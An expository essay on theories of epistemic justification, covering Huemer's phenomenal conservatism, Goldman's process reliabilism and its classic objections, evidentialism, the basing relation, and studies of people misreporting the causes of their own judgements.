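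The feeling of knowing fits the principle a little awkwardly. If a woman feels that she could name the capital of Australia, it seems true to her that she knows it. The principle would then give her some justification for believing that she knows the answer, but none for believing that the answer is Sydney. Confidence in a particular answer, or the sense that a familiar statement is true, is closer to what Huemer has in mind. *Affectivism about intuitions* goes further and suggests that the feelings fluency produces in these experiments are themselves intuitions.

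Huemer mainly argues that anyone who rejects the principle undermines her own position. People normally believe things because of how things seem to them. But a belief is justified only if its basis can justify it, and Ingrid's black cat could not justify hers. If seemings never justify anything, practically no belief is justified. That includes the critic's belief that seemings never justify anything, since she holds it because the arguments for it seem good to her.

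This does not directly prove the principle. Huemer also assumes that some beliefs are justified to some extent, and argues that anyone who takes part in a discussion must already accept this.

Hasan argues in *Phenomenal conservatism, classical foundationalism, and internalist justification* that the argument fails. Mizrahi (2014) argues in *Phenomenal Conservatism and Self-defeat Arguments* that supporters of rival theories can construct similar arguments for their own views, so this one gives no special support to Huemer's view. Huemer had already replied that those parallel arguments are unsound.

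The argument is weakest against someone who thinks that seemings justify beliefs only when they are reliable. Huemer answers that reliability plays no part in why people believe things, because they would hold the same beliefs if the world looked the same and their senses were hopeless. That is true, but it may not settle the matter. A nurse who believes that a patient has a fever because the thermometer reads 39 degrees would believe it just as firmly if the thermometer were broken and gave the same reading. It does not follow that she would have equally good grounds. She relies on the reading, but whether it is worth relying on depends on the thermometer. Huemer allows that someone who ties justification to reliability can accept his principle, provided that appearances are usually correct. So the argument makes it hard to deny that seemings sometimes justify beliefs, but does not show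 that they do so regardless of what produced them.

### The prospector and the angry face

Peter Markie devised a case to test that. Two people panning for gold look at the same nugget, and it seems to both of them to be gold. It seems so to one because he is an expert who has learnt to recognise gold on sight, and to the other, a beginner, because he badly wants to find some. Huemer's principle appears to give both men some justification for believing that the nugget is gold, but Markie thinks that only the expert has any.

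The distinction between wishing and seeming does not help here, because the beginner's wish has changed how the nugget looks to him. The man who hopes for heaven, by contrast, believes because he wishes.

A defender can first point out that the expert has more evidence, since he remembers being right before. The beginner probably also has a defeater, because he knows that he has never learnt to tell gold from other yellow minerals and, like most adults, he knows that hope can bias judgement. Huemer similarly argues that careless judgements usually leave people unjustified, but only because people have reason to think that carelessness leads to error.

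The remaining case is a beginner who has no idea about any of this. Here the defender has to accept that the beginner has some justification, and can ask what else he should think. The nugget looks like gold to him, and he is aware of no evidence against it. It would be stranger for him to insist that it was a worthless pebble than to call it gold.

Susanna Siegel's case, in *The Rationality of Perception* (2017), is harder to answer in this way. Before Jill meets Jack, she is afraid that he is angry with her. When she sees him, her fear makes his face look angry, and she concludes that he is. If that look counts as new evidence, Jill now has better grounds for thinking he is angry than before, even though she would have seen anger in a neutral face. Siegel compares this support to gossip. If Jill starts a rumour and it comes back to her from someone who got it from her, she should not count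 it as confirmation.

Huemer's defenders can again say that Jill is perfectly reasonable, because she knows nothing of her fear's effect. Siegel holds instead that an experience can itself be more or less rational, depending on what caused it, and that an irrational experience gives less support to the beliefs based on it. Her view explains what has gone wrong in Jill's case, but it also implies that Jill may be unable to find out how well justified she is, however much she reflects. Most internalists would find that hard to accept.

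The reply is a convincing defence of Jill's character, since she has not been careless and nobody could fairly blame her. But justification is supposed to make a belief proper from the standpoint of getting at the truth, and her belief does poorly by that standard because she would have formed it whatever Jack's face was like. The participants in the repetition experiments were in much the same position, though without the fear. A statement seemed truer to them because they had seen it before, and it would have seemed truer even if it had been false.

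### When ease is a good sign

Reber and Unkelbach (2010), in *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth*, argue that fluency, the ease with which a statement is processed, is usually connected with truth outside the laboratory. They take a belief to be justified if a reliable process produced it. Using Bayes' rule, they conclude that fluency raises the probability that a statement is true if most of the statements a person has encountered are true.

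How well ease of reading indicates truth depends on how many of the statements a person has already seen were true. Suppose a woman has to judge 200 statements, in 100 pairs of one true and one false. She has seen one statement from each pair before but has forgotten where, and those 100 now read more easily than the rest. If 80 of the 100 are true, a statement that reads easily has an 80% chance of being true, and one that reads less easily has a 20% chance. Without the feeling of ease, she could give each statement only a 50% chance. If just 50 of the 100 are true, ease doesn't help her judge. If only 30 are, a statement that reads easily is more likely to be false than true.

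The condition has to hold for the kind of statement a person is judging. Most of what she reads in a day may be accurate, but that does not help her judge claims about a medicine if most of what she has read about it came from its seller. The seller can also repeat one false claim until it is more familiar than any true one.

Familiarity can be a good guide even where most statements are false, if the errors differ from one another. Suppose 40% of the people who mention a certain bridge give the right year for its opening, and the other 60% are spread evenly over ten wrong years. A listener will still hear the right year most often. But if the 60% all give the same wrong year, that year will feel right to her. Koriat's misleading questions worked in a similar way, since what came to people's minds mostly favoured the same wrong answer.

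Finally, the ease of reading a statement is evidence that it is true only if the ease comes from having encountered the statement before, or from something else that correlates with truth. Clear print and skilled writing also make false statements easier to read.

People might still be safe if they noticed when the condition failed and stopped trusting the feeling. Some evidence suggests they can learn to adjust. Unkelbach (2007), in *Reversing the Truth Effect*, argues that people learn to treat fluency as a sign of truth because the two usually go together, and experimenters have reversed the effect by teaching participants to associate fluency with falsehood. Without such teaching, people seem to keep relying on fluency even where it is not a sign of truth. In the studies that Ye and colleagues combined, repetition raised the ratings of true and false statements by similar amounts, and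 the share of true statements in an experiment made no difference.

If a person recognises a claim from an advertisement she has seen twenty times, she can attribute the ease with which she takes it in, and her feeling that it is true, to repetition, which has no bearing on whether it is true. This explanation defeats whatever justification the feeling gave her, even on Huemer's principle.

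## Justification by reliable process

Process reliabilism holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, a way of forming beliefs that yields mostly true ones. The believer need not know that the process is reliable, or even what it is. On this view, a feeling of familiarity produced by advertising is a poor basis for belief because beliefs formed that way are often false. The philosopher Alvin Goldman gave the classic statement of the theory in *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979).

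### How Goldman reached the theory

Goldman wanted to explain what makes a belief justified without using "justified", "good grounds" or any similar term. He first tried principles that ignore where a belief comes from. One of them counts a belief as justified if the believer is incapable of doubting it. But during the Watergate scandal, someone might have been so dazzled by the presidency that no evidence could make him doubt Nixon's word, and his trust in Nixon would still have been unjustified. Another principle counts a belief as justified if holding it guarantees that it is true. Goldman's counterexample is Nelson, who believes a very complex mathematical truth because of confused reasoning. Nelson's belief is guaranteed to be true because a mathematical truth cannot be false, but he has no justification for it.

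Good premises do not help either if they play no part in producing the belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) gives the example of Arthur, who justifiably believes two things that together entail a third, but believes the third only through wishful thinking. Suppose, for example, that he has good reason to think that today is Sunday and that the shop closes at noon on Sundays. Like Ingrid with her black cat, he makes no use of his good grounds. He believes that the shop will close at noon today because he is tired of shopping.

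Goldman concluded that justification depends on what causes or sustains a belief. He noted that wishful thinking, guesswork, confused reasoning and hasty generalisation often lead to error and seem to produce unjustified beliefs, while perception, memory, good reasoning and introspection mostly lead to truth and produce beliefs that people generally count as justified. He proposed that reliability explains the difference. It also explains why justification comes in degrees. Someone who has had a good look at a mountain goat from 30 yards is better justified in believing that he saw one than someone who glimpsed it far away, because long, close looks lead to fewer mistakes.

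The reliability of a process is measured by its truth ratio, the share of the beliefs it produces that are true. Goldman set no exact threshold, because he thought the ordinary idea of justification was itself vague. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the ratio should be well above one half. It need not be perfect, so a justified belief can be false, as Gettier assumed.

Only a process type, meaning a general way of forming beliefs, can have a truth ratio, because each individual act of forming a belief happens only once. Goldman counted only what happens inside the believer's nervous system as part of the process, though some later reliabilists include the reliability of a speaker whose word the believer takes.

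### Two clauses and a history

Reasoning complicates this picture, because even excellent reasoning leads to false conclusions if it starts from false premises. Memory has the same limitation, since it can only preserve whatever belief a person had in the first place. Goldman therefore called a process *conditionally reliable* if it yields mostly true beliefs when the beliefs fed into it are true. His theory has two main clauses:

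- **Base clause:** a belief is justified if it results directly from a reliable process that does not take other beliefs as inputs.
- **Recursive clause:** a belief is justified if it results directly from a conditionally reliable process that works on other beliefs, and those beliefs are themselves justified.

A final clause adds that no other beliefs are justified. Suppose a woman sees that the street is wet and infers that it has rained. Her belief about the street is justified if her eyesight is reliable. Her belief about the rain is justified if her belief about the street is, and if inferences of that kind usually produce true conclusions from true premises.

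Applying the recursive clause many times creates a problem, much as Rescher's rule for plausibility did. Suppose a person's eyesight is right 90% of the time, and she then makes a chain of six inferences, each with a 90% chance of leading from one true belief to another. If a false belief never leads back to a true one, her final conclusion has a probability of 0.9⁷, or about 48%. If 90% is reliable enough, the theory still counts that conclusion as justified. Goldman admitted this in a note. He replied that he was describing the ordinary idea of justification, which people had formed without noticing the problem, and that a theorist with other aims could strengthen the clauses.

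The two clauses make the theory historical, whereas most rival theories hold that a person's justification depends only on her state at the time. In a later example of Goldman's, Sally read in a *New York Times* science story last year that broccoli is good for health. She still believes it but has forgotten where she learnt it. Someone else might have got the same belief from an untrustworthy source and forgotten that too. The two people may now be alike in everything they could report, yet Sally seems better justified.

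Sally could not defend her belief if someone challenged her, but on Goldman's theory it can still be justified. He held that people can have justified beliefs without knowing that they are justified, just as they can know something without knowing that they know it. Chicken-sexers' beliefs are justified for the same reason.

Goldman added one condition about what the believer has reason to think. In one example, Jones has accurate memories of being seven years old. His parents, whom he has excellent reason to trust, tell him falsely that he had amnesia at that age and later developed false memories. He ignores them and goes on believing what he remembers. A reliable process produced his beliefs, but they no longer seem justified, because his parents' testimony is a defeater, a reason to doubt what he remembers.

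One possible repair is to require that the believer justifiably believe his process is reliable. Goldman could not use this as a basic condition, because it uses the word "justified", which he was trying to explain. Weaker versions, which require only some belief about the process, would imply that animals and young children have no justified beliefs. He instead required that the believer have no other reliable process available that would have led him to give up the belief. Jones fails this condition because he has such a process available, which is to think through what his parents told him. The condition requires people only to recall and weigh the evidence they already have, not to gather more.

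This version of the condition has trouble when something removes the defeater. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alice sees a red vase, and a friend tells her it is white but under red light. Suppose she then learns he was joking. Believing what friends tell her is still a generally reliable process, and using it would still lead her to give up her belief, but she is plainly justified again. Some recent reliabilists therefore add a separate requirement that the person's total evidence support the belief.

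### Norman the clairvoyant

Laurence BonJour's best-known objection is a case in which a reliable process does not seem to be enough for justification. Norman is a perfectly reliable clairvoyant, but he has no evidence for or against the existence of clairvoyance or that he has it. One day he finds himself believing that the President is in New York, with no accompanying image or voice. The belief is true and his clairvoyance produced it, but BonJour thinks Norman is not justified in holding it.

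In *Reliabilism and intellectual virtue*, Ernest Sosa distinguishes several versions of the case of Norman the clairvoyant. Norman might have ordinary evidence that the President is elsewhere, evidence that he himself is not clairvoyant, or good reason to think that nobody could be. Goldman's condition about defeaters deals with these versions, but it is less clear that it can deal with the version in which Norman has no relevant evidence at all.

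Goldman later replied that people carry mental lists of processes they consider reliable or unreliable, and judge a belief by whether its source is on one of the lists or resembles something there. Clairvoyance resembles telepathy and other powers that most people distrust, so they judge Norman unjustified even after hearing that his power works. This is a believable explanation of their reaction, but it doesn't show whether the reaction is correct, because people's lists can be wrong. In a town that distrusted microscopes, the residents would call a biologist's well-founded beliefs unjustified, but that wouldn't make them so.

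Jack Lyons instead holds that a process can justify a belief without inference only if it belongs to a system that, like eyesight, developed through a mixture of learning and inborn constraints. He suspects that readers imagine Norman's power as the result of a recent accident with radioactive waste or a surgeon's prank. On his view, Norman's belief could be justified if he had been born with the power and it had developed as eyesight does. *Norman and Truetemp Revisited Reliabilistically* (2016) argues that the existing reliabilist replies fail. It proposes that Norman has a special kind of defeater, which it explains in terms of how his mind is supposed to function.

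The idea that Norman has a defeater seems the most promising, even without that addition. An ordinary adult who suddenly believes that the President is in New York, with no report, memory or image behind the belief, has good reason to doubt it, because such beliefs are usually guesses. BonJour can remove that reason by stipulating that Norman doesn't know this about such beliefs. But then Norman knows about as little of his own mind as a toddler does, and most people would agree that a toddler who sees a dog is justified in believing it is there. Zalabardo, in *BonJour, Externalism and the Regress Problem*, similarly objects that BonJour relies on a questionable idea of what responsible believers must do.

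Norman's case therefore gives Goldman a strong reason to keep his condition about defeaters, but a much weaker reason to require that people be able to trace their beliefs to a source. A chicken-sexer cannot trace his beliefs either, but if he has seen his sorting turn out right thousands of times, he has none of Norman's reasons for doubt.

### The demon's victims

Another well-known objection is that justification does not seem to require a reliable process. If an evil demon gave people experiences exactly like ours, but nearly all of their beliefs about their surroundings were false, their perception would be unreliable. Yet they would be reasoning from the same experiences as carefully as we do, so it would seem odd to say that our beliefs are justified and theirs are not.

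Goldman had already considered a kinder demon, who makes people's wishes come true. Wishful thinking would be reliable in that demon's world, but few people would say that it justified anyone's beliefs. Goldman was unsure how to respond, but one of his suggestions was to judge a process by its reliability in our world, wherever the believer lives. By that standard, the evil demon's victims also have justified perceptual beliefs, because perception is reliable here. Later philosophers have developed similar ideas. Juan Comesaña argues that "justified" has two readings, one about reliability in our world and one about reliability in the believer's. Jarrett Leplin and Peter Graham judge a process by how it works in normal conditions, which exclude interference by demons.

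Other reliabilists accept that the victims are unjustified but say they are not to blame. Goldman took a middle course for a time and called a belief "weakly justified" if an unreliable process produced it and the believer neither thought the process unreliable nor had any way to find out that it was. Sosa objects that this standard is too weak. He imagines a victim whose beliefs have nothing to do with his experiences. The victim seems to see a round white snowball and believes he is looking at a black cube of coal. He also believes he has a splitting headache, though he feels no pain. If he suspects nothing and has no way to find out, his beliefs are weakly justified, even though something has clearly gone wrong inside him.

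The replies that judge the victims' perception by how it works elsewhere can explain this difference. Ordinary victims have eyesight that would be reliable in our world, while the victim with the coal forms beliefs in a way that would be unreliable anywhere. These replies also explain why ordinary victims are better off than Jill, whose fear made Jack's face look angry. Her way of judging faces would mislead her even in a normal world.

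These replies, however, make reliability depend on how often a process is right in certain circumstances, and someone has to specify which. Suppose a reader learnt to trust print when newspapers were careful, and now lives among convincing forgeries. If the old conditions count as the normal ones, the beliefs she forms by trusting print are still justified, even though most of them are false. That is defensible as a judgement of whether she is reading sensibly, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether to rely on her beliefs.

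### The maple tree

Goldman recognised from the start that his theory needed a rule for sorting beliefs into process types. Conee and Feldman (1998), in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, argue that no such rule is available. In their example, a woman looks out of a window on a sunny afternoon, sees a maple tree and believes there is a maple tree near the house. She is good at identifying trees, so her belief is justified.

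But the process by which Smith formed her belief belongs to countless types. She used her eyes, she classified a tree by the shape of its leaves, and she identified a tree behind a solid obstruction, a window. Vision is fairly reliable, and judging that something is a maple from a typically maple-like leaf is more so. Identifying trees behind solid obstructions is generally unreliable, because most such obstructions are opaque. A type narrow enough to contain only this belief would have a truth ratio of either 100% or zero. Until the reliabilist says which type counts, the theory does not imply that Smith's belief is justified or that it is unjustified.

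Conee and Feldman require a solution to follow a general rule instead of picking a convenient type for each case, and to give sensible verdicts. It must also not covertly rely on another theory, for example by recognising only the two types "belief based on adequate evidence" and "belief based on inadequate evidence". They consider the prospects for such a solution "worse than bleak".

One proposal is to use the types that people ordinarily use. Most people asked how Smith formed her belief would say that she saw the tree. Olsson (2011), in *The Generality Problem Naturalized*, argues that part of the dispute is empirical, because it depends on how far people agree on such descriptions, and that work in psychology gives grounds for optimism. Eleanor Rosch and colleagues found that people naming an object overwhelmingly chose a middle level of description, such as "dog" over "animal" or "labrador".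 In one of the studies, at least 530 of 540 answers used the same middle-level word. According to Olsson (2016), in *Reliabilism*, Martin Jönsson then tested directly whether people agree by showing them film clips of characters coming to believe something. Most people described the process in the same way, and their estimates of its reliability correlated with their judgements of whether the character was justified.

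These results answer the complaint that there are too many ordinary types to choose from, but Conee and Feldman also complain that the ordinary types are too broad. A person who glances at a tree in the yard can tell that it is there, but not exactly how many leaves it has. If she forms a belief about each, most people would probably say that she "saw" both things, and a single truth ratio for seeing cannot make one belief justified and the other not.

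A second proposal uses psychology to identify the process that took place in the believer's head. William Alston suggested that only one of the many possible descriptions is psychologically real. Conee and Feldman reply that when a pot of water boils at sea level, the same event is a case of water boiling at that pressure, of water boiling, and of a liquid boiling, and all three are physically real. Choosing the most detailed description does not help either. Suppose Jones counts the notches around a leaf, divides by six, gets nine, and declares the tree an elm because he thinks nine is the magic number for elms. If only elms have leaves that look exactly like that, the most detailed type will be perfectly reliable, even though his method is nonsense.

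Lyons (2019) has since proposed a more careful version, in which the type is the complete procedure by which the mind processed the information, together with whatever affects how well the procedure works, such as the lighting and how the person directed her attention. This separates looking at a tree from counting its leaves at a glance. It may also deal with the Jones case, because a procedure applies to many inputs and his would presumably fail on other trees. But nobody can yet write out the whole procedure behind even a simple visual belief. A reliabilist can accept that, since she does not claim that people can find out how justified they are, but it makes her theory hard to apply.

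Other philosophers reply that the problem affects every theory of justification. Comesaña points out that any such theory has to say what a belief is based on, and argues that this leads to much the same difficulty. Michael Bishop argues that the problem arises whenever someone defends a belief by saying she formed it through a reliable kind of reasoning, and that any plausible theory must allow this defense. Conee (2013), in *The specificity of the generality problem*, disputes this and describes a form of the problem specific to process reliabilism. Even if Bishop is right, showing that other theories share the problem does not solve it.

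Goldman's own recent reply is more helpful. People can often learn from a process's results that it is reliable, without first deciding how to describe it. In his example, Henry watches Geraldine sink more than 80% of her shots at a basketball hoop, using roughly the same technique each time. He cannot describe her technique in any detail, but he can tell that it is reliable. But this works only while the shots are similar, since her record from close to the hoop is little evidence of how well she shoots from the halfway line.

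The generality problem is more serious in some cases than in others. Olsson notes that the reliabilist does not strictly need to identify a single process type, as long as the candidate types are all reliable or all unreliable. Most sensible descriptions of Smith's belief meet this condition, provided that "solid obstruction" is not a sensible description of a window. But a language model may be accurate on some subjects and poor on others, so that its process is reliable under one sensible description and unreliable under another. In such cases, reliabilism cannot be used to decide whether a belief is justified until someone justifies a choice between the descriptions.

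### Forecasts, old and new

A process can also become more or less reliable over time. Matthew Frise gives the example of weather forecasts. They have improved, so forming a belief from the forecast is more reliable now than twenty years ago. It is unclear whether a reliabilist should judge such a belief by the accuracy of forecasts on the day it is formed, over all the years up to then, or over some period in between.

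Averaging over the whole history seems wrong. A weather service that had greatly improved would still be marked down for its old mistakes, and one that had sacked its best forecasters would still get credit for their work. It makes more sense to judge a belief by the methods in use when the person formed it, which also fits the historical character of Goldman's theory. This makes Frise's question part of the generality problem, because forecasts made with old and new methods then count as different process types. It is an easier part, since changes of method can often be dated. But a method introduced yesterday has almost no record. The reliabilist can say that it is already reliable if it *would* yield mostly true beliefs, which is one of two meanings of "reliable" that Goldman left open, though nobody could yet confirm this from the results.

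Forecasters' beliefs come with degrees of confidence, which also raises the question of how to measure reliability in such cases. One measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between a person's confidence in a claim and the outcome, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance of rain every day, and it rains on 60% of days. She scores (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 on wet days and (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 on dry ones, an average of 0.24. Someone who always said 50% would do almost as well, at 0.25. Jeff Dunn and Weng Hong Tang object to using this score because a process that yields only moderate confidence would never count as highly reliable. Yet moderate confidence is sometimes exactly right, as when someone sees a dim shape that may be a horse.

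The forecaster does better on calibration, because her stated confidence perfectly matches the share of her answers that are correct. But Goldman pointed out that a person can achieve this easily. If 70% of her opinions happen to be true, she only has to hold each of them with 70% confidence, including those she has no reason to hold. Dunn replies that if the 70% was luck, the match would disappear in slightly different circumstances. Even if it wasn't luck, her calibration doesn't show that she can tell her better opinions from her worse ones.

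### Roxanne's fuel gauge

Jonathan Vogel's objection concerns a believer who uses a reliable source as evidence of that source's own reliability. Roxanne believes whatever her car's fuel gauge shows, though she has never had any reason to think that it works. The gauge does work well. One day it reads "full", and she concludes that the tank is full. She then reasons that the gauge reads "full" and the tank *is* full, so the gauge is right this time. After doing this many times, she concludes that the gauge is generally reliable.

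A reliabilist should, it seems, accept each step. Roxanne can see the gauge clearly, the gauge is accurate, and her deductions and generalisation are of reliable kinds. Yet she has not tested the gauge. If it had been stuck on "full" for months, she would have recorded just as many successes. She is certain to get a perfect record whether or not the gauge works, so by Bayes' rule the record is no evidence that it works.

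The difficulty arises for any theory, reliabilist or not, that lets people gain justified beliefs from a source before they have reason to think the source reliable. A theory that forbids this may leave them with hardly any justified beliefs, since they could not check their eyesight without trusting some other source, which they would also have to check. Most replies therefore let Roxanne believe the gauge's readings about the tank but try to block her conclusion about the gauge. One suggestion is to rule out any investigation that could never have counted against the claim it tests. Jonathan Weisberg suggests forbidding a kind of feedback. The readings support the claim that the gauge is reliable only when Roxanne adds her beliefs about the fuel level, which she got from the readings.

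Either rule gives the right answer about Roxanne, but neither follows from a truth ratio. Suppose that 95% of fuel gauges work and that everyone checks theirs as she does. They will all conclude that their gauges are reliable, and 95% of them will be right. Judged by truth ratio alone, this is an excellent way to form beliefs about fuel gauges, but it is defective because it would give the same result for a broken gauge.

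### Sensitivity, safety and proper function

Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge rules out beliefs with this defect by requiring *sensitivity*, meaning that the person would not believe the claim if it were false. Roxanne's belief that her gauge is reliable fails, because she would hold it even if the gauge were stuck. The woman who took the Sydney Harbour Bridge's opening date from a newspaper of that week has a sensitive belief. A lottery shows how sensitivity differs from a truth ratio. If each of a million people believes that their own ticket will lose, and one ticket wins, all but one of them are right. But none of the beliefs is sensitive, because each person would still believe it if their ticket were going to win, as the winner did.

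Nozick asks what the person would believe if she were using the same method. Without this condition about method, a grandmother who can see that her grandson is well might fail the test because, if he were ill, her family would keep him away and tell her he was fine. The test is still severe. A person who believes she is not a brain in a vat, fed with false experiences, would believe the same thing if she were one. So on Nozick's theory she does not know that she isn't one, though she may know that she has hands.

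*Safety*, which Sosa and Timothy Williamson among others have defended, avoids that result. It requires that the person could not easily have been wrong. If brains in vats are only a remote possibility, her belief that she is not one is safe. A belief can be unsafe even when a very reliable process produced it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilism* retells the case of Henry, who points out a barn to his son while driving through the countryside. The barn is real, but all the others in the area are painted fronts that look exactly like barns from the road. Eyesight is reliable in general, so a process reliabilist can say that Henry's belief is justified. But he might easily have pointed at one of the fronts, so his belief is unsafe, and on this view he does not know that it is a barn.

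Sensitivity and safety concern what would happen to a particular belief if things were different, whereas a truth ratio measures how often a general process produces true beliefs. Sensitivity and safety are also meant as conditions for knowledge, and someone can be justified in believing something without knowing it. The truth ratio is still needed alongside them. Nelson's mathematical belief could not have been false, so neither condition, in its simplest form, rules it out. A truth ratio does, if "confused reasoning" is the right description of his process.

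Plantinga's theory deals with processes that are reliable only by accident. In his narrower sense of "warrant", a belief has warrant only if it comes from faculties that are working properly, in the kind of environment they were designed for, and according to a design that successfully aims at truth. Goldman described a suitable case, though he used it against other theories. Suppose that anyone in a certain brain state automatically believes that he is in that state. A surgeon puts a patient into it, and the patient suddenly believes that he is in it. Beliefs produced in this way are always true, but the patient's belief seems no better justified than a hunch. Plantinga can say that it lacks warrant because the patient's mind is not working as it should.

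A faculty can be "designed" without a designer, because evolution can also give it a function, as Graham's version of the idea allows. But it seems to need some kind of history. If lightning happened to assemble an exact copy of a living person, the copy's eyes would have no design and no evolutionary past, so there would be no way they were supposed to work. The copy's beliefs about the trees in front of it would then lack warrant, even though it would identify the trees as accurately as Smith does. This conclusion is hard to accept, and a theory based on truth ratios can avoid it.

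## Reasons given and reasons relied on

Reliabilism allows a person to be justified even if she can't point to any reasons. Its main rival, evidentialism, makes justification depend entirely on the evidence she has. In *Evidentialism*, Feldman and Conee (1985) define it as the view that an attitude towards a claim is justified for a person at a given time if and only if it fits the evidence she has at that time. The attitude can be belief, disbelief or suspended judgement. Someone looking at a green lawn in daylight should believe that there is something green in front of him. Anyone who has tasted sugar should disbelieve that it is sour. Everyone should suspend judgement on whether the number of ducks in the world is even, because the evidence makes odd and even equally likely.

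### The case for evidentialism

Feldman and Conee think the most natural view of justification is that it depends on a person's evidence, and they defend this view mainly by arguing that nothing else makes a difference. For example, a paranoid man may be unable to stop believing that someone is spying on him. He is not to blame for the belief, but it is still unjustified because he has no evidence for it.

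A harder case, from Hilary Kornblith, concerns a vain young physicist who presents a theory and pays no attention when a senior colleague raises a devastating objection. If he notices that she is objecting, he has some new evidence against his theory. If he is too busy admiring his own talk to notice, Feldman and Conee hold that his belief is as justified as it was before the talk, and that his behaviour reflects badly only on his character. Their view is consistent, but it implies that a belief can stay justified because the person who holds it does not listen. Anyone deciding whether to rely on the physicist's theory would want to know that he does not listen to objections.

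Evidentialism does better with the cases that trouble reliabilists. The evil demon's victims have the same evidence as we do, so their beliefs are as justified as ours. Norman the clairvoyant has no evidence about where the President is, so his belief is unjustified. A reliabilist may reply that ordinary perceptual beliefs have no better support than Norman's. Feldman and Conee answer that a person who sees a book has a conscious visual experience as evidence, along with evidence that such experiences are usually accurate. Even a small child has some of this evidence, because adults have told her what she is looking at.

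The theory depends heavily on what "fits" means. A reliabilist could say that evidence fits a belief when believing on evidence of that kind usually leads to the truth, which would make reliability fundamental again. Feldman and Conee object that even in a world where evidence was mostly misleading, people who followed it would be believing as they should. That seems right about the people, but evidentialists still have to explain how fit is related to truth.

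### Being justified and justifying a belief

A person can have evidence for a belief without being able to produce it. Alston (1985), in *Concepts of Epistemic Justification*, warns against confusing being justified in a belief with justifying it, which means doing something to show that the belief is true or justified. A man who sees milk on the table is justified in believing that it is there, even if he has done nothing to show it.

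A more reasonable requirement is that the believer *could* justify her belief. Leite (2004) argues in *On Justifying and Being Justified* that being justified is ordinarily a matter of being able to defend one's belief adequately when asked. He imagines a man who insists on a surprising claim, gives reasons that plainly do not support it, and has no answer when told so. It seems natural to conclude that the man is not justified.

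But a three-year-old who sees milk on the table cannot defend her belief either, and would hardly understand the question. Robert Audi, whom Leite quotes, compares her to a child of good character who could not defend that character against criticism. The comparison suggests a different explanation of the man's failure, on which being unable to justify a belief is often a sign that it is unjustified but does not make it so. An adult who had good reasons would normally mention them, so his offering only bad ones is evidence that he has no good ones. The child's silence is not such evidence, because she would be silent however good her grounds were.

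Forgotten evidence is more awkward for evidentialists. Sally read about broccoli in a good newspaper but no longer remembers the article, so it is hard to count it as evidence she has now. Evidentialists can reply that she has other evidence, because the claim comes to mind vividly and with a feeling of confidence, and she has reason to think her memory is generally accurate. But Goldman's other believer, who has forgotten an untrustworthy source, has the same kind of evidence.

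Many evidentialists are also internalists, and accept that Sally and the other person are equally justified because their minds are now alike in every relevant way. For the same reason, in an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Memory*, a woman who justifiably believes there are boxes in her basement remains justified after a neighbour secretly steals them. This is a sensible way to judge what Sally and the other person should believe now, since neither has anything else to go on. But a friend should take Sally's word about broccoli over the other person's, because of a difference in their pasts that neither can remember.

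### Good reasons that do no work

A person may also have good evidence for a claim, remember it perfectly, and yet believe the claim for some other reason. Feldman and Conee discuss a man called Alfred, who is justified in believing one claim and in believing that, if it is true, so is a second. He also believes the second claim, but only because he likes the sound of the sentence. On their definition, this belief is justified because it fits his evidence, but it is not *well-founded*, their term for doxastic justification. For that, he would have to base the belief on evidence that supports it, and any larger body of his evidence would have to support it too. Goldman used Arthur's wishful thinking to make a similar point, but concluded that such a belief is not justified at all.

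Philosophers call the link between a belief and its basis the basing relation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers generally think that a belief must be based on a reason to be justified, but that this is not enough, because the reason may be bad.

The relation is hard to observe from outside. If Ingrid recited the crime figures to a friend, she might sincerely think they had convinced her, when in fact the black cat had. This would be a rationalisation, a reason offered for a belief that it did not produce or sustain. The friend could check every figure without discovering that Ingrid would have thought the neighbourhood dangerous without them.

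This way of describing Ingrid assumes that the basis of a belief is what causes it. *Recent Work On The Basing Relation* describes two standard objections to that view. One is that a reason can cause a belief in the wrong way. A woman might be startled by news of a fall in share prices, spill her tea, and so come to believe her leg is burnt. The news caused her belief, but it is not her reason for it. Supporters of the causal view have to explain what kind of causing makes a reason the basis of a belief.

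The other objection comes from Keith Lehrer, who imagined a superstitious lawyer. A tarot reading convinces the lawyer that his client is innocent of a murder. The reading prompts him to re-examine the evidence, and he finds a complicated argument that shows the client is innocent. He recognises that the argument is good, but the crime is so horrible that only his faith in the cards keeps him convinced. Lehrer thought the lawyer nevertheless knows, on the strength of the argument, that his client is innocent. Some philosophers therefore hold that a belief is based on a reason if the believer regards it as a good reason for the belief.

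Leite argues that when people sincerely state their reasons, they usually settle what those reasons are. Suppose someone asks whether you are willing to base your belief in a suspect's innocence on the testimony of a convicted felon. You would normally answer by considering whether the testimony is good enough, without investigating your psychology. And if your stated reasons are hopeless, you cannot excuse yourself by saying that your belief may secretly rest on better ones.

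Leite is convincing about what people can fairly be held to, but a sincere commitment to a reason does not guarantee that the belief depends on it. Given the same cards, the lawyer would have been just as sure of his client's innocence even if the evidence had pointed to guilt. Anyone deciding whether the lawyer's confidence is a sign of innocence therefore needs to know that it depends on the cards.

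### Shoppers and stockings

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people often cannot tell what caused their own judgements. In one study, they asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people preferred the one on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and virtually everybody denied that it had mattered when the interviewers asked directly.

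In another study, 81 students memorised word pairs and then did a word-association task. Some had learnt "ocean-moon", which the researchers expected to make them more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such pairs, the average frequency of the expected answers rose from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could remember the pairs, but they almost never gave them as reasons for their answers. Instead, they said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

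Nisbett and Wilson proposed that when people are asked what influenced them, they choose a plausible cause, using general ideas about what influences people. They gave 152 students an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, and some copies left out a passage describing a baby's messy crib. Removing the passage made no detectable difference to how moving the students found the extract. Yet 86% of those who had read the passage said it had increased the effect, and those who had not read it predicted much the same. The readers' reports were no better than outsiders' guesses, as one would expect if the readers were guessing too.

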